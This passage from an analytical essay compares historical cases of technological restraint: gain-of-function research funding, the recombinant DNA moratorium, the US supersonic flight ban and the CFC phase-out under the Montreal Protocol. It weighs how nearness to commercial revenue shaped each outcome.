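| Broader policy, 2024 | More kinds of federally funded work | President ordered its replacement a day before it was due to take effect |
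| Executive order, 2025 | Federal funding for "dangerous" work | 40 projects suspended |
| Prohibition, 2026 | Federal funding for seven kinds of result | Suspensions continue until reviewers and guidance are in place |

Revenue was close to zero throughout these years, while restraint tightened, loosened and tightened again, so revenue can't explain the changes. Alarming papers, laboratory accidents, a pandemic and a new president all match the timing better.

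### Why restraint was only partial

Scientists and officials never agreed on what they were restraining. The 2026 policy replaces "reasonably anticipated" with other phrases that need interpreting, such as "potential", which applies if experts would expect a dangerous result with "a non-trivial likelihood". A broad definition covers tuberculosis studies, while a narrow one misses unfamiliar bat viruses. Inspectors can more easily identify a product such as a refrigerant.

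State demand worked against restraint, since the agency best placed to stop the research was its main funder. But funding the research also gave the government unusual power over it, because federal money was a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that one of them could stop the work. The lack of revenue made restraint easier here because it left scientists dependent on grants, not because they had little to fight for. They had to obey whoever awarded the grants, whereas a company with customers can pay for its own experiments.

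That power covers only research that the government funds. GAO found that the health department could oversee privately funded work only if it involved pathogens on a special list, and White House officials couldn't say how much private work of this kind was going on. In April 2021 an official at one institution volunteered to CDC that the institution was planning to make a hybrid of two SARS viruses. CDC added such hybrids to the list that November. The 2026 policy doesn't close the gap, because it only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow the same rules and warns that failing to do so may count against them if they ever apply for it. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous research would take new legislation.

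Neither the Dutch nor the Chinese government copied the American funding pause. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he published his ferret paper, but it didn't forbid the experiments. In May 2013, a few months after the voluntary halt ended, a team in Harbin, China, published a study of hybrids between H5N1 and a human pandemic flu. A Chinese biosecurity law in force since April 2021 requires official approval for riskier biotechnology research.

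Defenders of the research object to treating any of this as a failure, because they never agreed to give the research up. In 2016 the government's advisory board on biosecurity concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies needed extra oversight, and it recommended reviewing them, not banning them. Defenders therefore see the work's resumption in 2017 as a sign that the system had done its job. That is a fair account of the funding pause, which shouldn't be cited as a case of researchers abandoning restraint out of ambition. It is a weaker defence of what followed, since a review system that may have missed many of the relevant projects didn't offer the protection that was supposed to justify resuming.

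Restraint on this research was incomplete, since similar work remained lawful elsewhere. A forecaster who looked only at time to revenue would have expected firmer restraint.

### Recombinant DNA: before and after the first companies

An earlier moratorium in biology, on some recombinant DNA experiments, began before there was an industry, and the rules that replaced it were still new when one appeared. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, such as a human gene inserted into bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including some that might spread antibiotic resistance or carry genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but nobody is known to have defied it.

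In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments, with stricter containment for those that seemed more dangerous, and to keep avoiding the most dangerous ones. NIH turned their advice into rules for its grant holders in June 1976. The moratorium held, and it ended with the precautions it was meant to produce.

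Money was closer than the scientists' caution might suggest. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months into the halt. Herbert Boyer, who co-invented the technique, had signed Berg's letter. In April 1976 he co-founded Genentech, the biotechnology industry's first great success. The company announced in 1978 that its bacteria could make human insulin, and the drug maker Eli Lilly agreed to sell it. US regulators approved the product in October 1982.

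The rules loosened over the same period. In 1977 Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, some of which would have bound private companies as well as grant holders, and passed none. NIH made its first large reduction in containment requirements in December 1978, and several more followed. Between Berg's letter and that first reduction, the wait for insulin sales fell from about eight years to about four. At a discount rate of 15%, the shorter wait alone would nearly double the present value of the income, and the proof that bacteria could make insulin must have raised it further.

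The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), attributes much of this change to commercial and political pressure. Part of her case concerns a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists agreed that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* could not turn into an epidemic germ. Wright argues that scientists lobbying against legislation presented this conclusion as a much more general reassurance, although the participants had left other hazards unresolved. Meanwhile, universities and companies were acquiring a stake in the technique, and few biologists still had a reason to dwell on its dangers.

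In an article published twenty years after the conference, Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser of Asilomar, argued instead that scientists had relaxed the rules because the feared hazards didn't appear. Researchers had tested some of the dangers directly. In one set of experiments, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. By 1995 laboratories had done a vast number of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to public health.

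The order of events doesn't settle whether reassurance about safety or the prospect of profit led NIH to relax the rules. The Falmouth meeting came more than a year before the insulin announcement, so some reassurance preceded the clearest sign of profit. But the mouse results were published in 1979, after the first big reduction in the rules. Two decades of safety show that NIH was probably right to relax them, but they don't show why it did so in 1978.

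Scientists also had their own reasons to want looser rules. Most of the biologists who lobbied Congress in 1977 owned no shares in a biotechnology company, but any of them could be beaten to a discovery. Several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, for prestige as well as profit. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it as safe, and had to repeat the work. In 1978 a Harvard team took its equipment to a British military laboratory because its experiment with human DNA needed the highest level of containment.

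Wright's explanation is strongest for the failed legislation, which would have given the government power over companies that did not depend on its grants. It is weaker for the laboratory rules, because NIH relaxed many of the limits on academic experiments while keeping a general ten-litre limit on bacterial cultures, the restriction that mattered most to manufacturers. NIH did grant companies exceptions, so they had some influence, but officials acting mainly for industry would probably have relaxed the general limit too.

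Gain-of-function research is a useful contrast with recombinant DNA, where reassuring evidence and commercial interest arrived together and the rules loosened. Gain-of-function research had neither, and its rules eventually tightened. Either difference could explain the result, so we can't tell from this comparison which one did.

The NIH guidelines that came out of Asilomar are also still in force after more than forty years of biotechnology sales. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove red tape for low-risk research (NIH, 2026).

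## Supersonic airliners: a distant profit and a long ban

Unlike gain-of-function researchers, the makers of supersonic airliners had orders from customers years before any such aircraft could carry passengers. Even so, Congress stopped paying for an American one in 1971, and the US government banned civil supersonic flight over the country in 1973. The ban was still in place when officials proposed repealing it in 2026. But the aircraft might have lost money even without a ban, so it is hard to tell how strong the commercial incentive to lift the ban was.

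### Why overland flight mattered

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns the pressure waves it makes. These build up into shock waves, which usually merge on their way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, not just when it passes the speed of sound, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles could disturb people along most of the route. Concorde's boom raised the air pressure on the ground by about 2 pounds per square foot (psf), which is only a thousandth of normal air pressure, but it did so within milliseconds.

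Speed is most valuable on long routes, and many of the busiest long routes cross land. Under an early plan, the Americans would have left Atlantic routes to the Europeans and built a domestic airliner with a range of 2,400 miles and a speed of Mach 3 (three times the speed of sound).

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency, later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested the public's tolerance of sonic booms by having military jets fly supersonic over Oklahoma City. Residents made 9,594 complaints of building damage. The successful claims came to only $12,845, mostly for broken glass and cracked plaster, but people disliked the noise even when it broke nothing. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes repealing the ban, attributes it to public anger over tests like these.

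### Congress stops paying

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963, seven months after Britain and France agreed to build Concorde. According to *Going Nowhere Fast* in Invention & Technology, he told Congress the programme would cost no more than $1 billion over six years, with the government paying at most $750 million. Boeing won the design contest with wings that swung back in flight, but they proved too heavy, and in 1968 it switched to a fixed wing. By 1971 the programme had spent nearly $1 billion without finishing an aircraft, according to *Advice and Dissent*, a book on scientists' role in the debate. Getting two prototypes into the air would have cost another $500 million or more, according to Gizmodo.

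By late 1969, airlines had reserved places in the queue for 122 of the aircraft but had not completed the purchases. Boeing had expected approval to carry passengers by mid-1974 but was two years behind schedule by 1969, so substantial revenue was at least five years away when Congress voted.

Environmental groups objected to sonic booms, noise around airports and possible damage to the ozone layer. Senator William Proxmire called the programme a waste of public money. A panel of White House science advisers, chaired by the physicist Richard Garwin, had recommended on environmental and economic grounds in 1969 that the government withdraw.

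The Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding in December 1970. The House still wanted the aircraft, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023) describes the deadlock that followed. On 18 March 1971 the House also voted against funding, by 215 to 204, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported. Six days later the Senate voted on an amendment to restore funding for the prototypes, which the League of Conservation Voters' *SST* (1971) puts at $134 million. The amendment failed by 46 to 51, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*. An attempt to revive the programme in May lost by a wider margin.

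If three senators had switched sides in March, the amendment would have passed. The objections to noise and cost may therefore both have been necessary, and we can't tell from the vote whether Congress was avoiding a harm or refusing a bad investment. Nixon had offered a way to separate the two objections. In his *Statement About House Approval of Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program*, he repeated a pledge not to allow production until "all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied". A senator who worried only about booms could have relied on that pledge and voted for the prototypes. But Collingridge's later work gives a reason to doubt that a government would stop after spending another half a billion dollars.

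The manufacturers had little of their own money at risk. GAO papers on the FAA's contracts for an experimental aircraft, evidently the SST, show that the contractors paid part of the costs but would be repaid if the government cancelled. In May 1971 the Senate voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested, according to the Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). Workers had no such protection, and HistoryLink attributes 7,500 layoffs to the cancellation. Labour unions were among the programme's main defenders, which suggests that jobs can create opposition to restraint long before a product earns revenue.

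### A ban with few American opponents

The 1973 rule is a clearer case of restraint because it saved the government no money. The Federal Register's *Civil Aircraft Sonic Boom* (1973) says the rule was meant to protect the public from sonic booms. From 27 April 1973, it barred civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States or its territorial waters without special permission. ELR's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) notes that the rule put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly faster than sound rather than on the people below.

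By then, there was no American supersonic airliner left to defend. The main losers were the British and French makers of Concorde, who had much less influence in Washington than Boeing. Two large American airlines, Pan Am and TWA, had already dropped their options to buy Concorde in January 1973. The airlines may have taken the ban into account, since the FAA had proposed it in 1970, but they had other reasons to doubt that the aircraft would be profitable.

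In 1978 the FAA limited the noise supersonic aircraft could make at take-off and landing, but exempted Concordes that had flown before 1980. This fits the weak form of the claim, since the aircraft already carrying paying passengers faced looser rules than any that might follow.

The overland ban held. According to the FAA, it has issued only four special authorisations for supersonic flight: to Scaled Composites for a spacecraft in 2003, Gulfstream in 2010, Boom Supersonic in 2024 and Hermeus in 2026. All were for testing or research, and none allowed an airline to carry passengers. The rule gave manufacturers a way to show that they could fly at supersonic speed without disturbing anyone, but for decades hardly any used it.

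### Concorde and the Tu-144

Britain and France continued with Concorde. Early forecasts were for sales of about 150, and at one point 16 customers had options on 74, but only 14 entered commercial service, all with British Airways and Air France. Passenger flights began in January 1976, from London to Bahrain and from Paris to Rio de Janeiro. Services to Washington and New York followed, and New York became the most important route because nearly all the journey was over water.

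Taxpayers had paid for almost all of Concorde's development, and the airlines obtained some of their aircraft for a small fraction of what they cost to build. British Airways eventually made an operating profit on those terms, but no manufacturer could have stayed in business selling Concordes at such prices. A crash near Paris in 2000 and the fall in air travel after September 2001 weakened the business further, and both airlines retired their fleets in 2003.

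Concorde did lose some business because of the American ban. In 1979 and 1980 the US airline Braniff flew it between Washington and Dallas, but had to fly it below the speed of sound. Passengers had little reason to choose it over an ordinary jet, and Braniff ended the service.

The Soviet government, by contrast, let the Tu-144 carry passengers over land at supersonic speed, from Moscow to Alma-Ata in what is now Kazakhstan. Service began in November 1977 and ended in June 1978, after only 55 passenger flights. This suggests that permission to fly over land was not enough to make a supersonic airliner succeed. But the Tu-144 was also unreliable, and because the state airline that flew it didn't set its own fares, its record is weak evidence of what passengers would have paid.

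### Restraint or bad business?

Concorde burned about as much fuel as a jumbo jet to cross the Atlantic, with roughly a quarter as many passengers. Fares had to be high, which kept the market small. Concorde could reach New York from London or Paris, but it didn't have the range for the long Pacific routes where speed would have saved the most time. The price of oil roughly quadrupled between late 1973 and early 1974. That helps explain why no more airlines bought Concorde, but it doesn't explain the 1971 vote or the March 1973 ban, which came earlier.

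Many people doubted the economics well before the oil shock. In the early 1960s, the airlines' trade association published requirements for an SST that were practically impossible to meet, as a warning to its promoters. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was sceptical, and a New York Times article quoted by Gizmodo asked why the SST needed government money if its commercial prospects were good. But the FAA's head, Najeeb Halaby, said that supersonic travel was coming "as surely as tomorrow", and the agency forecast a market for 500 aircraft by 1990.

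Suppose a private investor had put up the $500 million for the SST prototypes in 1971 and demanded a 15% return, with income starting five years later. By the discounting formula, the SST would have needed to make a profit of about $160 million a year indefinitely to provide that return, excluding the cost of a factory.

A later attempt ended similarly. In 1990 NASA and the big American manufacturers began studying a 300-seat airliner that would fly at Mach 2.4, with fares only slightly higher than on ordinary jets. The programme closed in 1999. Boeing's manager for the project told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that it "just wasn't clear to us that we could make a salable commercial airplane".

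This evidence doesn't prove that a supersonic airliner would have failed without restrictions. Investors in 1971 could already see an overland ban coming, and Boeing made its decision in the 1990s with the ban in force. Routes across the United States would have let manufacturers spread their development costs over many more aircraft. The ban may also have discouraged them from designing quieter ones, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) suggests when it blames "decades of stifling regulations" for the lack of progress. Still, a profit in the 1970s or 1980s looks unlikely, because manufacturers wouldn't pay for the SST themselves even while the whole domestic market was legally open to them, and the problems with fuel and range would have remained.

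The case therefore fits the claim without giving it much support. Restraint lasted more than fifty years while substantial revenue remained distant, but one could have predicted the same outcome from the aircraft's running costs, without considering revenue timing. The rival explanations also fit. Passengers had a good substitute in slower jets, and sonic booms make violations of the ban easy to detect. The SST is better evidence against another common argument, that a country can't stop because its rivals will carry on. The United States stopped while Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued, and it lost no important market.

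### Repealing the ban

A modest amount of supersonic speed need not produce a boom on the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground than at cruising height, so a shock wave heading down gradually bends back upwards. If the aircraft is flying slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the wave turns away before it arrives. In still air at typical temperatures, the highest speed at which this works is about

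$$M_{\max} \approx \frac{\text{speed of sound at the ground}}{\text{speed of sound at cruising height}} = \frac{340\text{ m/s}}{295\text{ m/s}} \approx 1.15$$

Wind and weather raise or lower this limit. Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company developing an airliner called Overture, demonstrated the technique with a small test aircraft on 10 February 2025.

On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban (*Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, Federal Register, 2025). On 30 June 2026 the FAA announced a proposal that would let aircraft exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure of any boom on the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twentieth of Concorde's. The FAA promised a second proposal later that year (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming*, 2026), and its deadline for final noise standards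 is June 2027. The House passed a bill on the same subject in March 2026, but it was still before Congress in August, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

The proposal would therefore replace the ban on supersonic flight with a ban on loud sonic booms. The table shows roughly how much flight time this would save between New York and Los Angeles, ignoring wind, climb and descent.

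| Speed | Flight time | Allowed over land under the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85, an ordinary jet | 4 h 25 min | Yes |
| Mach 1.15, with no boom on the ground | 3 h 15 min | Yes, with FAA approval |
| Mach 1.7, Overture's planned speed | 2 h 10 min | No |

Passengers would save about half as much time as Overture could save them at full speed. NASA is testing another solution, the X-59, an aircraft whose shape is meant to soften the boom to a thump. It first flew supersonic on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026) and reached its target speed and altitude a week later (Cameron, *NASA’s experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*, 2026). The FAA's proposal wouldn't yet allow these softer booms, because the agency considers the technology unproven for airliners.

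Commercial interest came before the repeal. Congress told the FAA to support civil supersonic flight in 2018, when several startups were designing aircraft, and United Airlines made a conditional agreement to buy 15 Overtures in 2021. The physics was not new. The FAA had accepted in 1973 that flight without a boom on the ground might become possible, and NASA had measured the effect before Boom did. The change was that a company wanted to use it and a president wanted American firms to dominate the market. This gives some support to the weak form of the claim. But officials still propose to forbid the harm that led to the ban, so their willingness to permit quieter flights doesn't show that they would have accepted louder ones to increase sales.

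Orders are also a poor guide to how near the revenue is. Aerion announced orders worth more than $11 billion for the supersonic business jet it was designing, but closed in 2021 because it couldn't raise enough money. The FAA knows of two manufacturers developing supersonic passenger aircraft, and it expects nobody to apply to operate one until the third year after the proposed rule takes effect. It estimates that the rule would save companies only $1.6 million in paperwork costs over five years, though it didn't try to value the flights themselves.

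Boom had aimed to carry passengers on Overture in 2029. In October 2026 United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said "It's not going to happen in '29", according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Boom expects to sell gas turbines for AI data centres first. Boom Supersonic (2026) announced a factory to make 2 gigawatts of them a year, or nearly fifty turbines of 42 megawatts each. In November it ran the engine core that the turbines will share with Overture (Kardoudi, 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). The turbines could help to pay for the airliner, or they could prove so much more profitable that Boom loses interest in it. Either way, Overture's first ticket sales were expected later than before, while the government was working to lift the ban.

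## CFCs: an established industry that was phased out

Supersonic airliners never became a normal business, so a ban on flying them over land cost their makers little. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, had been on sale for more than forty years when scientists first linked them to ozone loss, so their time to commercial revenue was zero. Under the strong form of the claim, restraint should have failed, but governments agreed to phase CFCs out, and the largest producer eventually urged US officials to move faster.

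### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Early refrigerators used coolants that could poison people or catch fire, and chemists at General Motors developed CFCs in the 1920s as a safer replacement. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel aerosol sprays, blow bubbles into foam and clean electronic circuits.

CFCs are so stable that they don't break down near the ground. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and release chlorine atoms. The chlorine then reacts with ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule:

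$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. With less ozone, more people get skin cancer and cataracts, and crops and fisheries probably suffer too.

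### The size of the business

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the chemical company DuPont, describes CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of US production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its rivals included ICI in Britain and Atochem in France.

Many more people used CFCs in their work than made them. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman estimated that the industries directly connected to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 Americans. In the late 1980s CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, which the company had reason to defend but could survive without, since it was roughly 2% of its sales.

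### The aerosol ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. Measurements by the British scientist James Lovelock had already indicated that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere.

DuPont and other companies put $3–5 million into research on the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also promised to stop producing the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. But Greenpeace, a critic of the company, cites a 1975 trade magazine in which DuPont's chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale".

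In 1975 Johnson Wax, one of DuPont's customers, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and the federal government banned most of them from 1978. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries took similar steps.

According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the move away from CFC propellants came too fast for DuPont to bring a less harmful propellant to market, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global CFC market because of the aerosol ban. European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. The ban is therefore good evidence against the strong form of the claim, since restraint held even though the chemical makers lost sales they couldn't replace. But the companies that sold the sprays lost much less, because they could offer pump sprays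 and roll-on deodorants instead.

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, including refrigeration, but they did not go ahead. Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the limits. The new Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%.

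DuPont also stopped its research on alternatives. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) reports that manufacturers expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Few customers would pay that while CFCs were legal. These years support the weak form of the claim, because the industry lost the market where customers could most easily switch but kept its main ones. Weaker scientific evidence also helped it keep them.

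### From the ozone hole to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Forecasters had expected a slow global decline, and their models had left out the reactions on polar ice clouds that turn chlorine into more destructive forms. The cause was still in dispute, but the ozone hole alarmed the public far more than the prospect of a gradual decline had.

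US law added pressure because the EPA had formally found in 1980 that CFCs endangered the public, which obliged it to act. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* describes how the environmental group sued when the agency did nothing and won a settlement that required a decision on domestic production. If the United States acted alone, American producers would again lose sales to foreign rivals, as they had with aerosols, whereas a treaty would bind those rivals too.

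By June 1986, CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales. That month two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began calculating how continued growth in CFC production would affect ozone. They found that it would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. DuPont's managers accepted their advice to cap production, and that September the company publicly backed international limits.

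The EPA pushed for a complete phase-out of CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 to 30. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to cut CFCs by half.

On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study. Eleven days later, an international panel reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7–3% over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

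Governments then tightened the treaty twice in five years.

| Agreement | Limits on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

The first schedule was generous to producers. The industry had said it could develop substitutes within about five years, and the first actual cut was nearly six years away, so producers had a chance to avoid a gap in sales. At a 15% discount rate, five years without sales would have eliminated more than half the present value of a steady business.

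### How the treaty works

Members of the protocol may not trade CFCs with countries outside it or import products from them that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators. The treaty also included a threat to ban imports from these countries of goods made using CFCs. Barrett credits these penalties with making the treaty self-enforcing.

Poorer countries had less reason to join. Rich countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but use was growing quickly in countries where many people were about to buy their first refrigerator. The treaty gave developing countries with low use per person a ten-year grace period, and they eventually had until 2010 to stop using CFCs. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries help poorer ones pay for the switch. The governments rejected a proposal to make companies license their technology, so DuPont and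 its rivals kept control of the substitutes.

The fund still operates. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, announced that members agreed in November 2026 on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. The treaty's technical experts had estimated a much higher figure, $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026).

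Scientific and technical panels regularly review the evidence and the available substitutes. Members can then bring forward the deadlines for chemicals already covered, and the change binds all members without a new round of ratification. This let governments begin with a target industry thought it could meet and raise it as substitutes improved. Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment.

### Why DuPont changed sides

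DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to science. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed its effect on the company's finances during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because DuPont had already begun moving towards substitutes in 1986. They think it also knew the new findings would soon bring stricter rules and wanted credit for acting first.

CFCs had become a poor business because the aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and their prices had risen no faster than inflation for more than a decade. The substitutes would be harder to make, so fewer companies could compete. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the most common CFCs, and hoped that one group, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), could meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. At five times the old price, that volume would bring in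 twice the old revenue, though DuPont would first have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on new plants. Customers could bear the increase, since the refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

Michael Parr, a DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, said that companies in this business make their money when a product is new and when it is near the end of its life. Limits on supply could raise the price of the old product and create a market for the new one.

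The small number of producers also helped. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the business, so each could expect a substantial share of the new market, and governments had few firms to persuade. Olson's theory explains how such a small group can organise, but not which side it will take. The same companies had organised against regulation in 1980, but by 1986 they expected it anyway and saw a way to profit from it.

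The phase-out was profitable for the industry, but companies did not volunteer for it. DuPont abandoned its CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and resumed work on them when the threat returned. Without government limits, the substitutes would have had hardly any market because they were more expensive.

### Were the substitutes ready before the treaty?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the treaty less credit. He argued in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so an agreement was largely in their interest. If so, governments may only have formalized a change that was already happening.

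Dugoua tested this by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes. She searched the text of US patents granted from 1976 and about 1.8 million articles for every known English name of each molecule. To estimate what would have happened without the treaty, she compared the substitutes with 28 hazardous air pollutants. These are industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, and she chose the ones whose counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. In simplified form, her model is

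$$N_{mt} = \beta\,(S_m \times P_t) + \lambda_m + \lambda_t + \text{controls}$$

*N* is the number of patents or articles that mention molecule *m* in year *t*. *S* is 1 for a CFC substitute and 0 for a pollutant, and *P* is 1 after 1987 and 0 before. The two *λ* terms remove lasting differences between molecules and changes that affected all of them in a given year. The controls account for the documents' subjects. *β* is the number of extra documents per substitute per year.

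In a second method, Dugoua compared the 14 substitutes as a single group with a weighted mix of pollutants whose earlier record matched theirs.

| | Yearly average per substitute before the treaty | Extra per substitute per year | Extra per year for the whole group, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, 1988–1992 | 5.4 | 21 | 84 |
| Articles, 1988–1995 | 2.2 | 13 | 49 |

The first method gives increases of almost 400% for patents and more than 500% for articles, while the second gives about 135% and 177%. The first method's estimates are higher partly because many patents mention several substitutes, and it counts those patents more than once. The smaller estimates are probably safer to rely on, but they still show large increases.

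Patents on CFC substitutes climbed gradually after the treaty was signed, with the first clear increase in 1989. This suggests that companies hadn't invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until a treaty made them valuable, since Dugoua argues that they would then have filed a burst of patents straight after signing. A company that held back an invention would also have risked a rival patenting it first. Consumer pressure doesn't seem to explain the rise either, because patents grew about as much for substitutes that weren't used in consumer products.

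Her comparison can't separate the effect of the treaty's signing from the effects of later events. The alarming ozone measurements and DuPont's announcement came six months later, and the estimates also include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments. Patent counts also don't measure how useful the inventions were. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the technical work was finished by 1987.

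The disagreement is partly about what counts as an existing substitute. Chemists had known about some of the substitute molecules since the 1930s, and companies already made one of them, HCFC-22, at large scale. For most of the others, companies still had to test for toxicity, find cheap ways to manufacture them and redesign equipment to use them. So when DuPont backed limits in 1986, it was already earning money from CFCs, while much of its revenue from replacements was uncertain and still years away. This makes the case somewhat stronger evidence against the strong form than it would be if producers had swapped one finished product for another.

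### Large benefits at a low cost

Barrett and Sunstein also emphasise that the treaty's expected benefits far exceeded its costs. In the late 1980s the EPA estimated that it would bring the United States more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century, at a cost of about $21 billion. The estimated benefits to Americans exceeded $1 trillion even if no other country joined. These sums depend heavily on how officials valued lives saved far in the future, but even if the EPA overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still have been more than ten times the costs.

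That ratio helps explain why governments wanted a treaty, but it doesn't by itself explain why producers failed to stop them. The benefits were spread widely, while the costs fell first on a few companies, a pattern Wilson calls entrepreneurial politics. The ozone hole gave campaigners the alarming event they needed. Luck may also have mattered, since President Reagan, who had been treated for skin cancer, overruled opponents of the treaty in his own administration.

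Dugoua adds that governments and companies expected the costs to be manageable if companies invested in research, but that the costs were not simply low to begin with. The first binding limits gave companies a reason to invest, and the resulting research made the next limits cheaper and easier to accept.

### Cheating and recovery

World production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty. The most serious known breach came to light in 2018, when scientists in the United States reported that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam, had risen since 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace around 7,000 tonnes of the increase, or roughly half, to eastern China. Undercover investigators found Chinese foam makers who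 used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and by 2019 global emissions of CFC-11 were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–2018 average. The treaty's scientific advisers published a separate account of the episode, WMO's *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021). China's emissions of CFC-12, another common CFC, fell by 72% between 2016 and 2024.

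The breach fits the weak form of the claim. Large chemical companies profited from the phase-out, or at least had a chance to, whereas a small foam maker gained nothing by complying and could save money by cheating. But the extra emissions were only a few per cent of the 1980s peak in global CFC-11 emissions, and they fell after scientists exposed them, so restraint held by the standard used for the other cases.

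Detection could still improve, but at their November 2026 meeting, members failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. The treaty also exempts ozone-destroying substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects that 3.6% will escape, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to a summary by the International Institute of Refrigeration.

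The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the air. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying substances over Antarctica have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared.

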